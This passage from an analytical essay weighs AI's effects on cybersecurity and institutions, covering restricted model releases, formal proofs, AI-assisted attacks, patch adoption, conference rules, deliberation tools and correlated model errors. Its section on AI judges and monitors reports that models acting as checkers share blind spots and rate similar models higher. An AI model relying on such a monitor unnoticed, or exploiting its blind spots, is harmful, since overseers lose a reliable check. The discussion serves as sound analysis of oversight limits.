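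Project Glasswing is an awkward case for Buterin, and for Narayanan and Kapoor. Buterin wants defences that spread power, but the project strengthened defence by giving the best tool to companies that were already powerful. Still, a family doesn't need access to the model if its browser installs the fix overnight. The project is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because a restricted release is a temporary form of nonproliferation. Defenders did well in the spring partly because attackers didn't have the model, so their success doesn't clearly support making such tools widely available.

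The restriction could not last long in any case. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

### Proving that a flaw isn't there

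A search for flaws can't show that none remain. Programmers often run fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. For example, the number of different 64-megabyte files has more than 150 million digits. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof for the project. Nobody is going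 to read them, but a computer checks every step, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

People still have to read the statement that each proof establishes, which can be narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without a crash or a memory error, but they might still do the wrong thing. For example, a payroll program with this kind of proof could pay everyone the wrong salary. Keles, who is very optimistic about the method, warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

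Even so, the method goes beyond what Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled. In their model, defenders win by finding nearly all of the N flaws. A proof shows that N is zero for one type of flaw in one piece of code, so an attacker can't find one by searching harder. The method also comes closer than most tools to Buterin's ideal of technology that protects better than it destroys, because a finished proof doesn't help an attacker, though a failed attempt at one might if it points to a real bug.

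### The autumn attacks

For several months defenders seemed to be ahead. In May, Insurance Journal reported that people in cybersecurity had reacted to Mythos Preview in a more measured way than people elsewhere, and that some thought the broader response was overblown. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

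By November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Johnson writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop. Attackers had become faster and more persistent at very low cost. Victims faced anything from service interruptions to intruders in their systems. At a November conference, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, Johnson adds.

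In the attacks the NCSC saw, none of the weaknesses were new, most victims could still have fixed them, and good practice would have prevented nearly everything. Automated attacks leave many traces for defenders to follow. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities that a typical criminal didn't already have. In the NCSC's view, AI hasn't made established security practice obsolete, but organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

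That may not stay true for long. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It did so, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the designers had planted no flaw for them to find. The result makes it riskier to assume that attackers will go on using old weaknesses, though the models were tested in a laboratory and not against a defended company.

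### Fixes that nobody has installed

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that automated vulnerability detection tends to favour defenders. The evidence from 2026 seems mixed, with record numbers of fixes followed by a wave of attacks, but it is easier to reconcile if we distinguish between a defence existing and people adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction for AI in general in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where adoption means use rather than availability. People take time to change how they work even when a product is free and instantly available, and the same is true of security updates.

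Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that any flaw the defenders find stops being a danger. A software maker may find a flaw and publish a fix, while a hospital that uses the software puts off installing it. Only one more number is needed to include this in the model. If a typical organisation installs a share p of the fixes, then

usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − p × min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker can expect the following number of usable flaws at such an organisation.

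| Flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 70% installed | 40% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

In the model, better detection eventually defeats the attacker if organisations install every fix. If they install 70 per cent, the improvement comes later and is much smaller. If they install half or fewer, every advance in detection helps the attacker. The model is crude, because real organisations fix the most dangerous flaws first and an attacker may need only one flaw. But it explains how the same tools could protect a phone that updates itself and expose a hospital that runs twenty-year-old software.

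Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore looks roughly right for software makers with good engineers and automatic updates. The autumn attacks don't refute it, since the attackers mostly used weaknesses that defenders had already found. But those attacks show that finding weaknesses was not enough to protect many victims. Nobody knows how many attacks the fixes from Project Glasswing prevented, so the year's evidence doesn't show how large the benefit was. Narayanan and Kapoor's recent doubts about the balance fit this mixed record.

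Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to Martin, Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. AI eases the technical problems much faster than the political ones. An attacker can let an AI agent try something and move on if it fails. A hospital's security team has to ask whether a fix will break the scanners, who will pay for the work, and whether the surgeons will accept an hour without their records.

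Money is one of the political problems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that made it so dangerous. Johnson adds that organisations may come out of it more secure. This may be right on average, but not for a clinic that closes after an attack.

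To speed up adoption, Buterin suggests in *d/acc* making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers even if most of the damage fell on other people. Critics could object that this punishes victims. It could also bankrupt small organisations that can't afford a security team, or push them towards the few large suppliers that can. A government could soften the rule by exempting anyone who had followed basic security practice, which would bring it closer to the sector-by-sector regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

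### Drift in a well-defended society

Suppose the imaginary welfare agency formally verifies its software, keeps its office air clean, and installs every security fix within an hour. These defenses don't prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without an attacker, so claimants still can't get a decision explained or overruled.

Defence could even speed up that loss. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours. A team that used to test each fix for two weeks can't do that by hand, so it will probably let an AI system test and install them, even though hurried fixes seem to have contributed to recent outages. After a few years, the people who understood the network may have left, just as the caseworkers did. The incentives Narayanan and Kapoor describe for defenders to adopt AI make this loss more likely, as does the temptation to automate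 information defence. For example, X began letting AI systems draft Community Notes in 2025, although people still rate them.

Some defences create much less dependence on AI than others. If an AI writes a proof about a piece of software and then disappears, the proof still holds for that version, and an ultraviolet lamp needs no AI at all. An AI agent that guards a network has to keep running, and its owner depends on whoever supplies it. Someone worried about drift could therefore favour defences that work without a running AI wherever there is a choice. Proofs still create some dependence, because they go out of date when programmers change the code, and an AI will probably write the new ones.

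Buterin responds to the structural objection by arguing that successful attacks also take power away from ordinary people, since he expects "rule by the strongest" if attacking is easy. A milder version of this happens in democracies. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government wide surveillance powers. One of them, which the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it, in a narrower form after 2015, until it lapsed in 2020. Companies can gain from attacks too. For example, a small hospital that has lost its files in an attack may hand all its systems to a large cloud provider.

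In the toy model of public influence, an attack like this causes a temporary drop and may also raise the rate of erosion, c, for as long as the emergency powers last. Preventing the attack avoids both effects, which gives people who fear gradual disempowerment their own reason to pay for good defences.

The reply convincingly answers anyone who thinks defence has nothing to do with drift, but it doesn't show that defence is enough. It also works only if the defence doesn't create the powerful protector that Buterin fears. He would want defences that are open and cheap enough for people to run themselves. Many of the fixes from Project Glasswing met that condition, since anyone could install them, but the model that found the flaws did not.

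## Adaptive institutions

Technology often changes faster than the rules that govern it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Legislatures face it on a large scale, and a hospital that spends two weeks testing each security fix faces a smaller version. METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to draft and pass, agents will be able to complete tasks about 64 times as long when it passes as when drafting began.

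In 2024 California nearly adopted an AI safety rule whose threshold came into doubt within months. The legislature passed SB-1047, which would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Buterin had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI. By January 2025, in *d/acc*, he thought it was too closely tailored to the conditions of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million (counting only the final training run), and developers were starting to spend more on running models and less on training them.

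A society can respond to AI by making its rule-makers faster or by choosing rules that need fewer revisions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly take the first approach, and Buterin the second. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster institutions, but they worry about who will run them.

### Better regulators, and more of them

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call for more technical expertise in government, partly because regulators who don't understand a technology tend to put it in the wrong categories. For example, a law that labelled all of welfare benefits "high-risk" would cover both the system that decides claims and a program that turns scanned forms into text. If a law distinguished only between automated and non-automated decisions, an agency that audits its system every week would face the same paperwork as one that never checks it, and would have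 less reason to audit.

A lack of rules can also do harm. American drone companies faced unclear liability until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that regulation and adoption often help each other.

They also want less procedure where it prevents officials from doing their jobs well. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls the problem a "procedure fetish", in which agencies add procedures to look legitimate and then lose legitimacy because they perform badly. Narayanan and Kapoor see dangers in adopting AI both too quickly and too slowly. New York City released a chatbot without adequate testing, and it told businesses to break the law. But if public bodies move too slowly, private companies may take over their functions with less accountability. Many people already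 ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because governments offer nothing similar.

The proposal to cut procedures is sensible, but it leaves open which ones. Procedures include both a nine-month process for buying software and a claimant's right to a hearing. An agency in a hurry may find the hearing easier to remove, because claimants have less power than the purchasing department.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other remedy is polycentricity, which means several regulators, ideally competing, instead of one. Each can try something different, a mistake by one affects fewer people, and the others can copy whatever works. The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. American lenders could once do this by changing the type of licence they held. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and was close to collapse within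 a year. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Countrywide's loans were bad before it moved, so the office didn't cause its near-collapse, but competition between regulators looks safer when companies can't choose which one oversees them.

### Rules that courts can stretch

Liability law needs less updating than a licensing rule because the principle that people can sue whoever harms them applies even to products that no legislator imagined. Buterin favors liability for this reason, and he would place it as close to the user as possible because the user decides what the AI does. Users who might have to pay for harm their AI causes would prefer one that keeps checking what they want over one that acts on its own for weeks.

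Many users, however, couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin replies that an AI developer's typical customer is large enough to be worth suing, so developers would still have to offer products that are unlikely to get their customers sued. He would also hold deployers and developers liable, since they have more money and can influence how safe a model is.

Even a large company may have too little to lose to spend enough on preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor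 doubt anyone can do that for AI catastrophes.

Buterin's idea of charging the owners of equipment that an AI takes over partly addresses this problem. Power companies, laboratories and data centres are easy to find and often wealthy, and the rule works even if nobody can identify who built or released the AI. He also suggests a sort of tax on control, under which developers who keep control of what they build must use perhaps 20 per cent of that control for public purposes. Those who build things they don't control would owe nothing. This suits his preference for open technology, but developers could escape the duty by giving up control, which is what people who fear an uncontrollable AI want to prevent.

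Courts are also slow, and they can impose liability only when someone has a legal claim. The woman whose benefit stopped could sue the welfare agency for her money, but she couldn't sue anyone for letting the caseworkers retire, because that broke no duty to her.

### A conference with too many papers

A scientific conference can change its rules much faster than a parliament can. In 2026, the committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to decide what to do about papers that their own authors might not understand.

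A good paper used to be decent evidence that its author understood the subject, because writing one without that understanding was very hard. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for STOC 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and possibly many more if it did nothing. Submissions to two other theory conferences had just risen by 50 and 66 per cent, and submissions to a large machine-learning conference had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

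Its 99 members debated the options and voted for a set of rules, which they describe as experiments. STOC's *Call for Papers* set 2 November as the deadline.

| Rule | What the committee wanted | A possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Fewer submissions, and so a proper discussion of each | Students lose places if their adviser is on many papers |
| Named authors | People who stand behind their work | Reviewers may favour famous names |
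| Papers public from the start | Finished papers, and reviewers free to use AI on them | Authors can't develop early results in private |
| A 20–30 minute video by a human author | Evidence that someone understands the paper | Weaker English may look like weaker understanding |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers | Help with research, writing and checking | Reviewers may rely on it too much |

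The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow raised several of these drawbacks in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He broadly accepted the changes, and would also have required every paper to include an AI disclosure, even if no AI was used.

STOC's public list then reached 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier total and slightly above the top of the forecast. The final number may be lower, because a paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so the total doesn't prove that the cap failed. But a limit per person can't control the total when AI lets more people write papers, since 600 people working alone could submit 3,000 without breaking the rule.

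The video tries to restore the evidence of understanding that a paper used to provide. Fortnow thinks it also adds some useful friction. AI could fake an author explaining a paper, but in September he thought this would be prohibitively expensive "at least for now". STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk themselves, though AI may help prepare the slides and organise the material. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

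The committee was worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions. A ten-minute live conversation would test this better than a recording, which nobody can question. If the 99 members shared the 1,665 conversations equally, each would spend less than three hours on them, although arranging them would be very difficult.

Other parts of the field are trying related ideas. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who suggest that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. This should be easier than testing STOC's authors, since a department interviews only a few people. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges mathematical institutions not to wait for one another, and thinks small conferences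 and journals are well placed to start because they can decide quickly.

STOC's sister conference, FOCS, is surveying its members. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask about caps, videos and public posting, and how the field should cope if AI improves substantially several times within one conference cycle. The survey is open until January 2027, and its results are not binding. If FOCS chooses different rules from STOC's, the field will be able to compare the results, much as Narayanan and Kapoor hope competing regulators would allow. But if AI does improve several times within one cycle, even an institution that rewrites its rules every year may be too slow.

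STOC will tell authors its decisions in February 2027. The three groups would probably judge the experiment differently. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether the committee still picked good papers, and whether it drops the rules that didn't work. Buterin would care more about whether outsiders can check the results without trusting the committee. He would presumably prefer the public papers to the private videos, and would most like proofs that any computer can check. Kulveit and colleagues would consider the experiment a success only if people in the field still understood the results and chose which questions to pursue.

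These standards can conflict. In one hypothetical case, by 2029 AI writes most of the papers, other AI systems check every proof correctly, and the listed authors give fluent talks from scripts they barely understand. The papers are selected excellently and anyone can verify the selection, but the field no longer belongs to its members in the sense that matters to Kulveit and colleagues. In the opposite case, the committee rejects a correct and important proof because its author can't explain it. That protects human understanding but delays a result others could have used.

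### Tools for collective judgement

Some institutions are slow because it takes people a long time to find out what they agree on. *d/acc* recommends software to help them do this: Community Notes where some participants want to mislead the rest, and Pol.is where people are reasonably willing to cooperate. In Pol.is, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The program groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that several groups support. Taiwan used it in a 2015 consultation about Uber. Participants disagreed about the company but largely agreed on some practical conditions, such as insurance for passengers.

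Buterin thinks prediction markets are useful in both settings. In a basic market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60 per cent chance. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend prediction markets, especially conditional ones. One market might forecast unemployment if a law passes and another if it doesn't. The organisers cancel the bets in whichever case doesn't occur. The gap between the two forecasts roughly indicates the law's effect, though it can mislead if the government would pass the law only in bad times.

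Both groups can therefore support prediction markets, but they may want different things from them. If AI systems become the best traders, prices could become more accurate while people stop taking part. Buterin could still use those prices to check official claims. Kulveit and colleagues want forecasts so that people can steer, and accurate prices alone don't guarantee that.

### A machine that looks for common ground

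The best-known controlled test of AI in deliberation used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its designers hoped to ease a conflict among three democratic goals, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma: counting everyone equally, involving as many people as possible, and having participants think carefully. A national vote can achieve the first two, while a citizens' assembly achieves equality and careful thought for only a few people.

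*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the members see. The members rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then writes new versions, and the group votes again.

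The experiments, which DeepMind published in 2024, had 5,734 participants. In one of them, a member of each group acted as a human mediator and wrote a rival statement. The others preferred the machine's version 56 per cent of the time, a clear but fairly modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would do. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while people took several minutes.

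Groups ended up less divided than they began. The revised statements won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra effort people had put in. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after criticism gave the minority more than its share. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success. This is useful because a public body can inspect and change a voting rule much more easily than it can inspect a language model.

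DeepMind repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly, with a sample chosen to represent the British population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the assembly, which met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Groups of four or five people discussed nine divisive policy questions, with about 15 minutes for each. Unlike members of a real assembly, they heard no expert witnesses and had no time set aside for gathering facts. So the result shows that people can approve a joint statement quickly, but not that the statement is wise.

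On some topics, groups moved in the same direction, but it is hard to tell how much they persuaded one another and how much the machine's wording persuaded them. AI can improve a conversation without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) ran a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested phrasing to one person in a divisive online conversation. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their opinions on policy did not change.

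### Delegates that speak for people

The Habermas Machine still takes up each participant's time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest going further by giving people AI delegates that would faithfully argue for their interests and keep up with decisions made too fast for a person to follow. They also suggest faster and more representative democracy, and institutions that stay robust even when human work is obsolete. They don't describe such an institution, but a plausible example is a court that keeps enforcing a citizen's rights when the state has no economic reason to care about her. They also warn that direct democracy alone might not help, since AI could reshape the culture in which people form their opinions.

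*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates already debate on users' behalf. Each user's agent interviews them, keeps a written memory of their views and joins debates while they are away. The agents propose joint statements and rank them, and the website keeps recalculating the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them something it did that may misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions.

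Low and colleagues then compared the opinions within each debate, using a similarity measure on which identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting the user, averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, and agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were no more distinctive.

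The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the simplest explanation is that the agents often expressed the views that language models tend to produce on a topic. If so, using agents to remedy disempowerment could make it worse, because millions of people could be represented in every public debate by agents that all express much the same views.

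Faithfulness is also hard to define. Low and colleagues cite a proposal by Daniel Jarrett and others that a delegate represents someone well if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. But people sometimes change their minds in a debate, as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did. A faithful delegate would therefore need to yield when the person would have, without giving up positions the person would have kept.

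### Who pays, and who has to adapt

The work of adapting often falls to people who did not make it necessary. At 25 minutes each, videos for STOC's 1,665 papers would total nearly 700 hours, not counting preparation. Authors make the videos and volunteer reviewers judge them, while the rules require nothing of the companies whose products caused the increase in papers.

Long before the current debate about AI, critics of resilience policy objected that it tends to make individuals responsible for coping with risks while governments step back. The political theorist Jonathan Joseph made this argument in 2013. A famous American advertisement of 1971 told viewers that people start pollution and people can stop it. Makers of cans and bottles backed the campaign, and the industry opposed laws that would have made it take its containers back. A campaign for "AI literacy" could work in a similar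 way if it taught people to spot fake videos and asked nothing of those who profit from them. It is hard to say how many experts share this criticism. Elon University canvassed 386 experts on AI in 2026, but it didn't select them at random, so their replies can't show what experts in general believe.

The criticism applies to parts of all three programmes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control at the lowest practical level, which gives users and deployers more to do. Buterin would make users pay for the harm their AI does, and owners of hacked equipment pay for harm that someone else's AI does. People with AI delegates would have to keep checking what their delegates had said. These demands don't make the measures wrong, because people who can protect themselves depend less on a protector, but measures that need everyone's time will work best for people who have time to spare.

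Taxes would shift some of the cost of AI back to the companies that profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed, and they want stronger safety nets for people who lose work. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, both to redistribute money and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. These subsidies go beyond compensation because they would pay to keep a caseworker, for example, in her job rather than support her after she lost it, as a safety net would.

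Who pays such a tax depends on the market. Suppose the welfare agency pays its AI supplier £10 million a year and the government introduces a 20 per cent tax on the supplier's revenue. If the supplier has to absorb the tax, it raises £2 million, enough for 40 caseworkers who cost £50,000 each. But if the agency can't switch suppliers, the supplier can raise its price to £12.5 million and keep £10 million after tax. The government then collects £2.5 million, all of it from the agency's budget. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a measure costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and their argument about shifted burdens also applies to these taxes.

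AI companies have started to fund some of this work. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and technical work on AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on several programmes, including AI resilience. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years to spend, though spending may well speed up. This is still a lot of money for a field that governments have neglected. But the foundation's wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI, so it can afford more resilience work when the company does well, and it has a financial conflict of interest in funding work that would slow the company down.

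An earlier OpenAI programme shows how funding can narrow the questions people ask. In 2023 the company paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found several shared assumptions that hardly anyone had stated. The researchers encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company has much more reason to ask the public how its chatbot should answer a delicate question than whether to release the chatbot at all. Tax money distributed by an independent body would avoid some of this pressure, if the tax could pass.

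### Adapting by automating

An overloaded institution can usually adapt fastest by giving more of its work to AI. Before STOC's 2026 conference, for example, its *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback on their papers from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. For 2027, reviewers may also use AI, and the committee is looking into tools to help them.

The committee expects reviewers to use AI "to support, not replace, their judgment". This becomes harder as the number of papers grows. A member with 40 hours can spend five hours on each of eight papers, but less than two and a half on each of 17, which is about 1% of this year's list. It would be reasonable to have an AI system read every paper first, or to have one reject the obviously weak papers. Each step would probably improve the conference by its own standards.

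Kulveit and colleagues describe the same process in government. AI officials would work at all hours and apply policy consistently. They wouldn't take bribes, build up their own power or object to orders. The public might notice lower crime, less corruption and better services. To Narayanan and Kapoor, a government that achieved this with proper audits would have adapted well. Kulveit and colleagues use the scenario as an example of relative disempowerment, in which citizens still vote but can no longer understand or change much of what the state does. They see the loss of officials who might refuse an order as part of the danger.

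Both views are partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that an institution that refuses to automate may lose its influence anyway, if the public gives up on it and turns to private companies. So people who fear disempowerment can't simply recommend slow automation. But if an institution automates every time it falls behind, it will eventually hand over everything without ever deciding to.

Suppose a recession triples claims at a welfare agency. An AI system could clear the backlog in a week, while hiring and training caseworkers would take six months and leave thousands of families without money in the meantime. Almost anyone would use the AI. The disagreement is about what the agency should do with the time it has saved once the recession ends. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a smaller agency with good audits. Kulveit and colleagues would want it to use some of the savings to keep people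 with the authority to reopen a case, even in years when hardly anyone asks them to.

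## Redundancy and access to powerful AI

Engineers build redundancy into systems that mustn't stop, and a caseworker who is hardly needed in a normal year is one form of it. In arguments about AI, the word covers at least three things. *Fallback* is spare capacity, such as a second data centre or an official who can decide claims from paper files. *Diversity* means relying on systems that differ enough that a single flaw won't affect them all. *Wide access* means that many independent companies, governments and individuals hold powerful AI, so that no single holder can dominate the others or cut them off.

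A society can easily have one of these without the others. If a thousand hospitals download the same model and run it on their own computers, access is very wide, and no supplier can cut them off. But they all share the same blind spots. Narayanan and Kapoor, Buterin, and Kulveit and colleagues all have reason to support fallback and most kinds of diversity, but they disagree about access.

### Working without the system

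In December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Employees restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand, long before anyone had repaired the computers. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls that they knew how to use. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

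A fallback can have less capacity than the system it replaces. Suppose the imaginary welfare agency receives 1,000 claims a day and its system fails for a week. Ten caseworkers who can each decide 20 claims a day by hand could handle only a fifth of them. If they start with people who can't buy food, most of the others can wait a week without serious harm. At £50,000 each, the ten caseworkers cost £500,000 a year, which looks like waste in any year without a failure. They also have to keep up skills they seldom use.

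### Ten services and one flaw

Suppose a city has ten services, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, they would have been down together for about four thousandths of a second since the Big Bang. If all ten rely on one AI model and fail only when it does, they are all down together for about 88 hours a year.

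Real services are in between, and even a little shared downtime makes a big difference. The middle row of the table shows the case where a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause common to all ten.

| | All ten down | At least one down |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻²⁰ of the time | 9.6% of the time |
| A tenth of downtime shared | 0.1% of the time | 8.7% of the time |
| One shared model | 1% of the time | 1% of the time |

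The right-hand column is a decent argument for the shared model. If a claimant needs all ten services to get paid, because one checks her identity, another her income and so on, she is better off when they all fail together. Using different models helps when one service can stand in for another, but when every service has to work, it only adds more ways for something to go wrong.

Ethereum, the platform Buterin co-founded, deliberately runs on several programs, written by separate teams but following the same rules. In January 2024 a bug disabled one of them, Nethermind, which ran on roughly 8 per cent of the computers that validate transactions, and the network kept running. But most of the other computers ran the same program, Geth, so a similar bug in Geth would have been much more serious.

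### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from ten suppliers doesn't make their failures independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if failures were independent. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

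Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in 2025. On one widely used set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so an agency that buys the two best models on the market may get less diversity than it expects.

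Suppose the welfare agency has a second model check the first, and a person looks at every claim on which they disagree. There are 10,000 claims, and each model gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 25 claims, and if they gave the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, 15 bad decisions would get through. If the same claims are difficult for both models and both are wrong on 200, then 120 get through at the same rate of agreement. The second model is still worth having, because it catches 380 of the first one's 500 mistakes. But the mistakes it misses probably fall on people whose circumstances are unusual, and a second agency's models would be likely to misjudge the same people.

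The same problem affects the AI judges and monitors in which Narayanan and Kapoor place some hope. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. An experienced caseworker is in many ways a worse checker than a good model, but her mistakes are more likely to differ from those of the model she is checking.

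### What broke in November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, computer failures disrupted email, flights and banking. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considered three explanations: a coordinated attack, hurried security fixes, and an illusion created by nervous news coverage. He concluded that most of the trouble came from the fixes, because AI had found so many flaws that engineers racing to repair them were crashing their own systems. US officials were giving much the same explanation by 24 November, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

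The causes that the organisations gave fit this less neatly.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Linked to a security fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in gateway servers | Unclear |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A router installation that went wrong | No |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technical issue, with no details | Unknown |
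| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system | Possibly |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance on a classified network | Yes |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Unknown |

The NSA is Thompson's best example. The agency's statement mentioned only routine maintenance, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems hadn't come back up after engineers patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. AI had helped find those flaws.

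Thompson gives the wrong day for JPMorgan's failure and makes it sound more widespread than it was. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that it happened on the Monday and that other banks, including Bank of America, had trouble only with transactions that involved Chase. A hurried patch may have caused the bug, since *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also made that connection. JPMorgan's spokesman said only that the problem wasn't "cyber-related".

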